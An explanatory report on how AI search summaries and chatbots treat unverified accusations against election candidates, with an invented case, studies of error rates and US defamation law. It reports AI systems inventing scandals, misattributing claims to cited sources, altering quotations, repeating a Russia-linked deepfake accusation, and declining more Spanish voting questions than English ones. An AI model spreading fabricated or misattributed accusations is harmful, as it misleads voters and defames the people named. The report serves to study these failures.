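# How AI Search Summaries Should Handle Unverified Claims About Election Candidates

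## How an AI search summary comes to make a claim about a candidate

An AI search summary is a short text that a language model writes from web pages to answer a question someone has put to a search engine or chatbot. The most widely seen are Google's AI Overviews, which have appeared above the list of links on many results pages since May 2024. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity produce the same kind of text when they search the web before answering. Voters ask all of them about candidates, and during a campaign some of those questions concern accusations that nobody has yet checked. What a summary should say about such accusations is an open question, and the answer depends partly on how the language model produces the summary.

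In a February 2026 survey, 60% of American adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results at least occasionally, as did 72% of those under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026). Far fewer people deliberately ask a chatbot about an election. A second Pew survey in October put them at 8% of adults, according to a local news report, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Of that group, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read about candidates or election issues.

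### An invented case: Ana Holt

Ana Holt is an invented candidate. Twelve hours ago someone posted a video accusing her of taking a bribe, and a voter now asks a search engine about it. The search engine retrieves ten pages. Six repost the video, one is a statement by an opponent, two are from Holt's own campaign, and the last is a local news story that does not mention the accusation. No reliable page confirms or refutes it.

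Six of the ten pages are reposts that trace back to one video, so they count as a single source. The opponent and Holt's campaign each have a stake in whether people believe the accusation. The local news story doesn't mention it, but the reason is unclear. The reporter may have looked into the video and found nothing worth printing, or may have finished the story before the video existed.

### False, unverified, invented and misattributed claims

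People tend to use "misinformation" or "hallucination" for several different errors that a summary about Holt could make. A false claim is one that the evidence contradicts. "Holt took a bribe" will be a false claim if bank records later show that no money changed hands. Tonight it is an unverified claim, a factual statement that no reliable source has yet confirmed or refuted, and it may turn out to be true. A system that treats every unverified claim as false will eventually deny something that happened.

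An invented claim comes from the language model and has no source. For example, the summary might put Holt's alleged bribe at $40,000 when none of the ten pages mentions a sum. Language models write by predicting likely words, and stories about bribery usually include a figure. The sentence would look like the others in the summary, even though nobody had ever made that accusation.

Misattribution is a mistake about who said something, and it has two forms. In one, a person gets credit for words they never said. For example, *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, a November 2026 framework for auditing AI agents, uses a fixed set of search results for each test question, and one set contains an article that misattributed views about 9/11 to the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed. In the other, a source gets credit for a statement it does not contain. A summary might link the sentence "Holt is under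 investigation" to the local news story, which doesn't mention an investigation. The citation would be wrong even if prosecutors had opened one.

### Deciding whether to show a summary

A search engine first determines whether to generate an answer to a question. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives only general conditions. Overviews are for searches where they add something to the ordinary results and where the company has "high confidence in the quality of the responses", and they may not appear for breaking stories. Google does not publish the thresholds, so outsiders have to run searches and count how often overviews appear.

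*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary Google results, AI Overviews and the Gemini chatbot on 14,212 queries. It asked what every sitting member of the US Congress, and the runner-up in each member's last election, was known for. It also covered 863 topics that were trending on Google in December 2025. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026.

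| Searches | Share with an AI Overview | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| What a named politician is known for | 93.8% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Representative sample of real users' searches | 51.5% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Trending topics | 8.1% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Topics trending for five days or less | 4.8% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Topics trending for more than five days | 12.7% | Grossman and colleagues |
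| Trending searches about politics | 7.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| Trending searches on any subject, worded as questions | 64.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Trending searches on any subject, worded otherwise | 9.5% | Xu and colleagues |

The gap between politicians (93.8%) and trending topics (8.1%) is probably due in part to a safeguard for fresh news, since overviews become more common as a topic ages. But wording matters too. Grossman and colleagues asked a full question about each politician, whereas most trending searches are a few keywords. A voter who types only "Ana Holt" may therefore see only links, while one who types "did Ana Holt take a bribe" is more likely to get a summary. Xu and colleagues got one for 39.8% of the searches that began with "did".

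That last figure covers every subject from sports to science, and neither team reports a rate for accusations against candidates. How often Google would hold back in a case like Holt's is unknown. It has not always held back. After a gunman shot the right-wing commentator Charlie Kirk in September 2025, AI Overviews spread an unverified claim that Kirk was on a hit list of Ukraine's supposed enemies, and in answer to another search misidentified someone as a possible suspect, according to Bansal (2025), in *What Does It Take To Moderate AI Overviews?*

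### Retrieving the pages

If the question does get an answer, the software collects pages for the model to work from, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The model turns the voter's question into several related searches that run at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. For Holt these might include "Ana Holt bribe video" and "Ana Holt investigation". This rewriting can introduce errors. A contract worker who rates AI Overviews for Google told Bansal that the model's searches are sometimes entirely off topic.

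Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini drew on different pages from ordinary search when answering queries about politicians. Both cited government sites such as congress.gov less often. AI Overviews cited large news outlets more, including the New York Times, Politico and AP News. Gemini relied more on Fandom, which hosts fan wikis, and on Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. Across the wider set of queries, Gemini never cited Reuters, the BBC, CNN or 18 other popular publishers, all of which block Google from using their pages in the chatbot.

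It is less clear whether this makes the sources worse. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets, gives medium or low credibility ratings to 11.4% of the sources that AI Overviews used for politicians and 15.0% of Gemini's, against 10.6% for ordinary search. But it rates only about half of the sources, and the difference between AI Overviews and ordinary search is under one percentage point. Xu and colleagues used a different credibility score and found that, on trending politics searches, the sites AI Overviews cited were on average more credible than the links below them. The evidence of poor sourcing is stronger for Gemini than for AI Overviews.

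But a good average does little to prevent errors that come from a single bad page. Hours before the boxers Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua fought in December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner, and the AI Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained that result.

Some people deliberately publish pages containing false claims. In August 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. A Russian influence operation had made up the remark, and six of the ten repeated it as fact, the technology site The Decoder reported. AI answers can also draw on ordinary campaign material. Mike Gehrke, a Democratic researcher, tested AI answers about candidates in the 2025 elections. In Campaigns &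 Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, he describes one that cited an opponent's campaign ad as a factual source.

Two voters with the same question may also get answers from different pages. When Grossman and colleagues ran a search twice at the same moment, with the same type of device and location, the two AI Overviews shared on average 66% of their combined sources, compared with 78% for ordinary results. Small edits to the search, such as adding a question mark, made the overviews' sources overlap even less, and the wording of the answers tended to change too.

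### Data voids and the first hours

Retrieval is most likely to go wrong when there is little to retrieve. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" for searches that turn up few or no useful results. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) explains that a search engine with little good material to return is more likely to return bad material, and that anyone who knows where the gap is can fill it.

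Their main example is Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town that hardly anyone had searched for until November 2017, when a man opened fire in a church there. People with a political agenda used Twitter and Reddit to link the town, and soon the gunman, to Antifa, the far-left anti-fascist movement. Within hours they had influenced the first page of search results and the suggestions that appear as a user types. Journalists began asking whether Antifa was involved. Vice and the fact-checking site Snopes published corrections, but many people had already searched by then.

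An accusation against a candidate follows the same timetable. Searches jump as soon as the video spreads, while a reporter needs hours or days to find the person who supposedly paid the bribe, obtain records and ask Holt to respond. Her name may already appear on hundreds of pages, but perhaps none of them mentioned "Ana Holt" and "bribe" together before the video, so nearly everything a search for the two can find comes from the people who posted and reposted it. Legitimate news does eventually fill this kind of void, as Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) recounts from a later report by Golebiewski and boyd, but it may come too late if the election is a day or two away.

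Google says it has made changes that limit AI Overviews in data voids, and gives uncommon and nonsensical searches as examples. Holt's case might be harder to catch because the search makes sense, many people are running it, and it returns ten pages. Software would have to recognize that six of those pages are copies before it could tell how little information there is. Removing the copies would not solve the problem, because, as Golebiewski and boyd point out, new bad pages easily replace them as long as no good ones exist.

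### Writing the text

The model then condenses its material into a few sentences. According to Search Engine Journal, Nikola Todorovic, a director of software engineering at Google Search, has said that AI Overviews draw on snippets, titles and any further context available from the page. Working from fragments makes some mistakes easier. Suppose a search also brings up a snippet about an Anna Holt whom a court in another state convicted of fraud. Unless the surrounding words make clear that she is someone else, the summary may attribute her conviction to the candidate. Chirag Shah, who studies search at the University of Washington, told Bansal that errors can also arise because the model finished training weeks or months before it interprets pages that may be only minutes old.

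The voter's wording can also mislead the model. "Why did Ana Holt take the bribe?" assumes that she took one, and an answer that gives a motive accepts that assumption. Current systems can catch a false assumption in a question. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot they tested, and Google's AI Overview, corrected the question. But the shelling had happened in June, the test was published at the end of August, and NewsGuard had fact-checked the story. Twelve hours after the video, a model can find no fact-check of the accusation against Holt.

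A summary can also drop the attribution from a claim. During the Sutherland Springs episode, Newsweek ran a headline that blamed Antifa for the murders and ended with "According to Far-Right Media". Search engines cut long headlines short, so the results page showed the accusation without those last four words. The same can happen when an AI system compresses a page into one sentence. If Holt's opponent declares that she "sold her vote" and the summary reads "Holt sold her vote", the summary presents a rival's charge as fact, even though every word comes from a real page. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy program MediaWise, told Bansal that early rumors come back from AI systems "stripped of context and returned as authoritative answers".

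### Attaching the citations

The last step is to link the text to its sources. In 2026 Google began placing more links next to the passages they support, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search*. This makes checking easier, provided that the linked page supports the passage. Xu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with the pages they cited and found that a minority of claims were not supported. Sometimes the page contradicted the claim. One overview described Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight around the Moon, as orbiting the Moon, but the cited page said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. More often, none of the cited pages the researchers could read contained the claim. For instance, one overview named a ticket seller for the Coachella music festival that none of its sources mentioned.

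A link to the local news story would damage Holt most, because the story is the only one of the ten pages that comes from a newsroom. A summary that read "Holt took a bribe, local media report" would attribute to the paper an accusation it never printed, and a voter who did not open the link would have no way of knowing.

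## Documented errors about politicians

### The fake video about James Talarico

In October 2026 a real candidate, James Talarico, was in much the same position as Ana Holt. He was the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas, running against the Republican Ken Paxton. On October 20, the day after early voting began, an account on X posted two videos in which a man claiming to be a former student accused Talarico of sexually assaulting him in 2012 at the San Antonio middle school where Talarico taught. The accusation was false. Someone had used AI to impersonate a real former student. The fact-checking site Lead Stories reached the real student by phone the next day, and he said that he was not the man in the videos and that Talarico had never abused him (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026).

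The X post with the fake video about Talarico went up at 10:10 on Tuesday morning, Texas time, according to the timestamp in its ID number. About 15 marketing bots reposted it first, according to Sellers's *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* (2026). Larger political accounts followed, including one with more than 185,000 followers. The security company Alethea counted over 850,000 views of the videos within 24 hours, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026).

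On Wednesday morning, when the post was almost a day old, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot chatbot repeated the false accusation. Google's AI Overview did too, though none of the pages it cited mentioned the accusation. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, describes the test in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Google and Microsoft did not respond to NewsGuard's requests for comment.

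Google's safeguards for breaking news and data voids did not prevent this overview, even though the question was about a named candidate in one of the country's most closely watched races. A test on one morning can't show how many voters saw such an answer, and Brandt notes that only some of the language models repeated the claim.

The first fact-checks came that afternoon. Time stamps on the saved pages that Lead Stories links to give a fairly exact order of events. At 11:54 a.m. on Wednesday the original post was still up. At 1:01 p.m. Lead Stories searched Google News and found no report of the claim from an established news outlet. By 1:46 p.m., about 27 and a half hours after the post, NewsGuard had published its findings. Lead Stories published its article later the same day. PolitiFact followed on Thursday with its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", in an article that Ravitch (2026) reposted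 in *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake*. By then X had suspended the account.

For roughly a day during early voting, a search engine could retrieve almost nothing reliable about the accusation, but it could retrieve reliable pages about the surrounding details. Talarico had taught at that school from 2011 to 2013, the Texas Tribune had written about his teaching career in January, and the man whose identity the forgers took had been his student. A system that checked those details would have found them correct, which might have made the accusation look better supported than it was.

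The videos contained an accusation against Talarico, but the former student had not accused him of anything, so an AI system could not safely have answered "yes" when asked whether Talarico had been accused. "A former student says Talarico assaulted him" would have misattributed the accusation and smeared Talarico, and adding "allegedly" would not have fixed it. On Wednesday morning, the system could accurately have said only that an X account that nobody had identified had posted a video making the accusation.

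Lead Stories ran both videos through a detection tool from the company Hive, which rated them 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. Lead Stories had those results by 12:24 p.m., before it could find any news coverage. The ratings were good evidence against the videos, but people can also use AI to present a true accusation, and the interview with the real man settled the matter. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most failed to identify AI-generated images, audio and video, sometimes including their own, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

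On October 21, Graphika, a company that studies influence operations, concluded with high confidence that the videos came from Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University professor who studies such campaigns, reached the same conclusion. The group had used nearly the same story in October 2024 against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president and also a former teacher. Brandt thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting language models this time or benefited when they picked up its material.

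Copies of the videos were still online nearly a week after the fact-checks, some with hundreds of shares, the Associated Press reported in *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (MPR News, 2026). The report also describes a fake newscast about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, that used the name and photograph of a former intern. She called the claims it attributed to her "completely made up". Linvill thinks that video probably came from the same network.

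### Scandals that nobody had alleged

People invented the Talarico accusation, and AI systems passed it on. In other cases the language model has produced the accusation itself.

On October 30, 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who was running for governor of Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to complain about an answer from Gemma, a Google model that developers can download and build on. When asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma produced a story about her 1987 campaign for the state senate, in which a state trooper said that she had pressured him to get prescription drugs for her and that their relationship included non-consensual acts. None of this happened. There was no such trooper, and Blackburn first ran for the state senate in 1998. Gemma also gave links to news articles, but Blackburn wrote that they led to error pages and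 unrelated stories.

As with the imaginary $40,000 bribe in Holt's case, the model probably wrote what such stories usually contain, including links. Google responded that it had never meant Gemma to be a consumer tool for factual questions. It removed the model from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, but kept it available to developers.

Google's defense has some merit, since few voters will ever ask Gemma a question. A search summary also draws on retrieved pages, which should make inventions of this kind less common. But in Blackburn's case nobody had made the accusation, so a search for it would have turned up little. If the software writes an answer anyway, the model has to produce it with little source material.

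In 2023 Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in the Australian state of Victoria, learned that ChatGPT was saying he was guilty in a foreign bribery scandal and had been sentenced to prison. The scandal was real and involved Hood's former employer, Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. But Hood had reported the bribes to the authorities and was never charged with a crime.

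ChatGPT was then writing mostly from its training data, without looking anything up. Articles about the scandal would have placed Hood's name close to words like "bribery" and "guilty", and the model probably learned the association but not who had done what. The same mistake could affect any candidate who has investigated corruption, testified about it, or been the victim of a crime.

Hood's lawyers wrote to OpenAI in March 2023 and threatened a lawsuit, but he never filed one. OpenAI eventually filtered his name. In December 2024, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "Brian Hood". The filter prevents the false claim, but it also stops ChatGPT from telling anyone that Hood exposed the bribery and blocks answers about everyone else with his name.

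Microsoft's Bing Chat, now called Copilot, made similar errors even though it did search the web. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two European research organizations, asked it about the Swiss federal election and the Bavarian and Hessian state elections of autumn 2023. Their *Generative AI and elections* (2023) found factual errors in about a third of its answers, including wrong election dates, outdated lists of candidates and invented controversies. In one answer, the chatbot alleged that a Swiss member of parliament had taken money from a lobby group, financed by drug companies, to argue for legalizing cannabis.

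Many of these answers cited a real page that had the facts right. The model introduced the errors when it wrote the answers, so better sources alone would not have prevented them. The citations made the errors more credible by attributing them to newspapers or public bodies that readers had reason to trust. The researchers told Microsoft about the problems that October and saw little improvement when they tested again a month later. Microsoft said it was working on the problems and would have its tools ready for the 2024 elections.

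### Changed quotations and outdated facts

Errors about politicians are often less dramatic than an invented crime. In February 2025 the BBC published a study in which its journalists graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about the news. Thirteen percent of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article. Answers from ChatGPT and Copilot also identified Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister and Nicola Sturgeon as the leader of the Scottish government after both had left office.

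A small change to a quotation can matter a great deal when someone is answering an accusation. Suppose Ana Holt says, "I have never taken money from a contractor." If the summary quotes her as saying she never took money from "that contractor", it narrows her denial, and readers may wonder whether she took money from others. The cited page will contain her real statement, but only readers who compare the two word by word will notice the change.

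The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then repeated the exercise with the BBC on a much larger scale. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from the same four assistants, in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers, while 20% had serious accuracy problems.

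Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than the others, mostly because of its sourcing. This agrees with Grossman and colleagues' findings on the pages Gemini uses for politicians, though their method was quite different. In response to the BBC's first study, OpenAI said it had worked with partners to make citations more accurate.

The broadcasters organized this research themselves and have an interest in the result because they object to how AI companies use their journalism. They also asked the assistants to use the participating broadcaster's material where possible. This made it easy for journalists to see whether an answer had distorted a story, but ordinary voters wouldn't word a question that way. The results are therefore better evidence of how assistants summarize news stories than of how often voters get wrong answers.

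### How often the answers are wrong

The largest study of AI answers about the 2026 midterms comes from Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), an American organization founded by Page Gardner. IFPG commissioned the work from Dewey Digital, part of the Dewey Square Group, a consultancy founded by Democratic strategists. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the researchers had collected 151,872 answers with nearly 1.6 million citations by late October.

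The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete, the suggestions that appear while someone types a search. The questions covered every candidate in 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governorships. The topics were likely winners, policies, comparisons between candidates, their backgrounds, controversies and voting rules. The researchers put the questions to seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Google's AI Overviews, and Google's AI Mode, a version of Google Search that works like a chatbot.

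Across all the questions, 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error. The share rose to 10.9% when misleading claims counted too, so more than half of the faulty answers misled without a clear error. A summary of an unverified claim can also mislead without stating anything false. "Holt faces questions over an alleged bribe" would be accurate within minutes of the video, but a voter might still take it to mean that investigators or journalists had found evidence.

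In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date on some stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The choice of product mattered more than what the voter asked. Three quarters of the clear errors came from just two of the seven products, Claude and Copilot. About a third of Claude's answers on how to vote contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

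Error rates also depend on how often a product declines to answer. From September, the researchers asked four questions in both Spanish and English in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. On voting questions, 32% of the Spanish attempts ended in a refusal, a technical error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. When the answers cited official sources, only 15% of those links led to a page in Spanish.

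AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics found a different gap between languages in 2023. Bing Chat made errors in 37% of its German answers but only 20% of its English ones, and it avoided the question in about 40% of cases. We can't predict from either result how a product will treat an accusation, but a company that tests only in English could miss both kinds of failure.

The questions in IFPG's study that come closest to Holt's case were based on the main attacks against candidates in ten races likely to be decisive. In the answers to these questions, reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, fell from 18% of citations to 4%. Local news rose to 31%, compared with 17% in the study as a whole. Partisan outlets, social media and fact-checkers also gained, although partisan outlets still made up only 8.3%.

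Much of this happens because Wikipedia may have a good article on a candidate's career but nothing on last night's attack ad, so the model relies on whoever has written about the ad. If local reporters have investigated it, the change is probably for the better. If they haven't, the model is more likely to draw on partisan pages and social media posts. The outcome depends on how much local journalism a state or district still has.

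All of these attack questions concerned Democrats, so the study can't show whether AI products treat attacks on Republicans differently. Readers have reason to want that comparison, given who commissioned and carried out the study. For these questions, Gardner reports only which sources the products cited and gives no separate error rate. IFPG planned a final report for early November, with more than 300,000 answers and a full account of its methods.

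In May, Forum AI, a company that evaluates how AI models deal with news and other contested subjects, published an audit with far worse figures. It put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and xAI's Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Bloomberg Law describes the audit as Forum AI's own study and names no outside client, but Forum AI sells evaluations and stands to gain from showing that AI products need them.

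| Reported by | Products tested | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, 2023 | Bing Chat | A factual error | About a third |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | A serious accuracy problem | 20% |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | Any significant problem | 45% |
| Bloomberg Law, May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | At least one factual error (election questions) | Nearly 36% |
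| Bloomberg Law, May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | Failure on accuracy, bias or sources (election questions) | 90% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Seven chatbots and search products | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Seven chatbots and search products | A clear error or misleading claim | 10.9% |

The 90% failure rate includes answers that a grader thought were biased or poorly sourced, even if every fact in them was right, so it does not mean that nine in ten answers were false. Adding these criteria can only raise the total, and careful graders will disagree about bias and source quality.

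The gap between 36% and 5.1% is harder to explain, because both figures count answers with at least one factual error. Forum AI included Grok and left out Google's search summaries. Its audit also came out five months before IFPG's October results, and AI companies update their products often. The difference in questions probably mattered more. IFPG used common searches, many of which have a short, settled answer, such as a candidate's party, while Forum AI set out to test how chatbots handle the news.

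Answer length could also have a large effect. If each sentence an AI system writes had an independent 2% chance of containing an error, a three-sentence answer would contain at least one error about 6% of the time, and a 20-sentence answer about 33% of the time. A study of the longer answers would then report an error rate more than five times as high, even though the system was equally reliable per sentence. The gap also widens because IFPG counted only "clear" errors in its lower figure. The published numbers don't show how much of the gap each difference explains.

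For ordinary questions about candidates and voting in 2026, IFPG's figures are the better guide, because IFPG used real searches and included the summaries that most voters see. They are a poor guide to a night like the one after the Talarico video, because most of IFPG's questions already had published answers and a new accusation has none. NPR's test has a similar limit, because the foreign propaganda that chatbots mostly rejected had already been addressed by fact-checkers. The AI summaries above search results did less well. A product could be right 95% of the time over a whole campaign and still repeat a false accusation that people are searching for in the last two weeks.

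## Defamation law in the United States

If an AI search summary falsely tells voters that Ana Holt took a bribe, she can sue the company behind it for defamation. She would have a hard time winning, because under American law political candidates must prove more than private citizens. It is also unclear how that law applies to text that no person wrote. The best guidance so far comes from four lawsuits, all in trial courts. A judge has ruled on the evidence in only one of them, and the AI company won.

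### What a candidate has to prove

According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant published a false and defamatory statement of fact to someone else, was at fault, and caused harm. The statement must also be about the plaintiff, which is rarely in doubt when a voter has searched for a candidate by name.

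An accusation of bribery is clearly defamatory. Holt would have to prove that she never took the money, because the plaintiff generally bears the burden of proof on matters of public concern. The accusation may be unverified when the summary appears, but a court will judge it much later, with bank records and sworn testimony. Minor errors don't make a statement false in law if its main point is true, so if Holt did take a bribe, she could not win damages just because the model's figure of $40,000 was made up.

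In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court similarly held that altered words make a quotation false only if they materially change its meaning. Holt might meet that test if a summary changed "a contractor" to "that contractor" in her denial.

Publication means that someone other than the plaintiff received the statement, and one voter is enough. But Holt would have to prove what that voter saw. Because overviews vary from one search to the next, she would need screenshots from voters or records from the company.

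A candidate would also find it difficult to prove that one summary made her lose the election. Many states presume some harm when the statement accuses someone of a serious crime, but the money would still come years after the vote. American courts very rarely order anyone to stop publishing something before a trial, so Holt could not count on a judge to order the summary removed by election day.

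### Actual malice

Most candidates' defamation cases fail because the candidate cannot prove fault. The standard for fault comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had won $500,000 over a civil rights advertisement that contained several small errors. The Supreme Court overturned the award and held that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The justices worried that people would otherwise keep quiet about true things they could not prove in court.

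In 1971 the Court applied the rule to candidates in two cases decided on the same day. In one, *Ocala Star-Banner v. Damron*, a Florida newspaper had reported that Leonard Damron, a mayor running for county tax assessor, faced a perjury charge. The accused man was his brother James, whom the editor had never heard of. Damron lost the election. A jury awarded him damages, but the Court set them aside because he had to prove actual malice. An AI system could easily make the same kind of mistake. If a summary wrongly attributed to Holt the fraud conviction of Anna Holt from another state, she would also have to prove actual malice.

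*St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) explains what counts as reckless. Phil St. Amant, a candidate in Louisiana, read out on television a union member's claim that money had passed between a union leader and a deputy sheriff, Herman Thompson. St. Amant had not checked the claim, but the Court ruled for him. It held that carelessness is not enough and that Thompson had to show that St. Amant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the claim. But the Court said a jury may disbelieve a publisher who swears he believed a story if he made it up or based it entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call.

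The anonymous video about Holt is much like that phone call, so a newspaper editor who repeated its accusation as fact would run a real legal risk. Candidates do sometimes win defamation suits. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Court upheld a $200,000 award to a candidate for judge in Ohio. A newspaper had printed an accusation against him a week before the election without listening to a tape or interviewing a witness, either of which could have settled the matter. The justices concluded that the newspaper had deliberately avoided the truth.

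A summary about a candidate may also name other people, such as the contractor who supposedly paid Holt. If the contractor is a private citizen, he will usually have to prove only negligence, so he could have a strong case over the same sentence even though Holt's case is weak.

### What a company knows about a sentence its software wrote

Normally, no employee reads an AI search summary before a voter does. This is a problem for a plaintiff because actual malice depends on what people knew. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Meghan Adams (2026) explains that a plaintiff suing an organization must trace that knowledge to the individuals responsible for the publication. This requirement can be strict. In *Sullivan*, the Times had articles in its own files that contradicted the advertisement, but the Court held that this did not prove the newspaper knew about the errors. By the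 same reasoning, a contradiction between a summary and the page it cites would not alone prove that the search company knew the summary was false.

A plaintiff might argue instead that the company knows its models invent things and releases them anyway. That argument failed in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that she found Walters was a public figure, as a commentator with a large audience, and had not shown even negligence. To prove actual malice, he needed evidence that someone at OpenAI realized this particular answer was probably false. The law professor Clay Calvert writes for AEI that a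 general possibility of mistakes was not enough.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman reads the decision as implying that a company that takes steps against hallucination cannot have acted with actual malice. That seems too generous to companies as a general rule, because a company could reduce its overall error rate and still ignore a specific complaint about one sentence.

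Disclaimers gave OpenAI a separate defense. Riehl had accepted terms warning of incorrect output, seen other warnings and received made-up answers before. ChatGPT had also told him that it could not provide the information he wanted. Cason concluded that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact. A search company can't assume that a voter who searches for Holt's name has had any of these experiences. *Defamation in the AI Era*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, calls the grounds for the ruling narrow and points to harder cases in which companies ignored repeated warnings.

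### Telling the company

Holt's best chance of proving actual malice is to tell the company about the error. Her complaint would have to identify the sentence, show why it is false and reach someone who can stop it from appearing again. If it did appear again, she could argue that the company knew it was false.

The timing of Holt's complaint would help her more against a search engine than against a newspaper. In *Sullivan*, the Times refused to retract the advertisement, but the Court considered that poor evidence of what the paper knew when it printed the ad. A search engine keeps showing answers to new voters, so Holt's lawyers could argue that each display after her complaint was a new publication by a company she had already warned.

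Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, relies heavily on notice in a lawsuit he filed against Google in October 2025. According to the lawsuit, Google's legal department received written complaints from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements he is suing over. He says Google's AI tools made those statements about him between August and October, including that women had accused him of sexual assault and that he took part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. He alleges that the tools invented all the claims and their sources. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

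On July 24, 2026, Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss. She made no finding about what Google knew. Delaware lets a case continue if success is possible, even if unlikely, and Adams had not seen the letters. She wrote that they might have identified the same statements and reached the people who could correct them. Starbuck will now have to find evidence that they did. Law professor Eugene Volokh wrote on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), that continuing to publish after executives and lawyers knew about the falsehoods might be enough to show actual malice.

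Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to a deliberate bias against him and to giving 2,843,917 users false information about him. For now, Adams has allowed Starbuck to rely on both allegations. Volokh called such admissions "red herrings", and he is probably right, since a system that invents criminal convictions can also invent user statistics.

James Keene's case against Google involves a false citation. Keene worked as a prison informant for the FBI, and his memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May and June 2025 AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence, in one instance for murdering three women. Most of the searches were about his net worth. The overviews linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain these claims, and one included the words "according to Wikipedia".

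On September 14, 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let Keene proceed over three of four overviews, but not the one that said Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking". Keene had pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, although the conviction was later removed from his record. Google had argued that readers could check the linked page. Durkin answered that someone who searches for a fact has no reason to doubt the overview and that a citation makes further research seem unnecessary, according to extracts in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). He considered relying on an overview very different from Riehl's use of ChatGPT.

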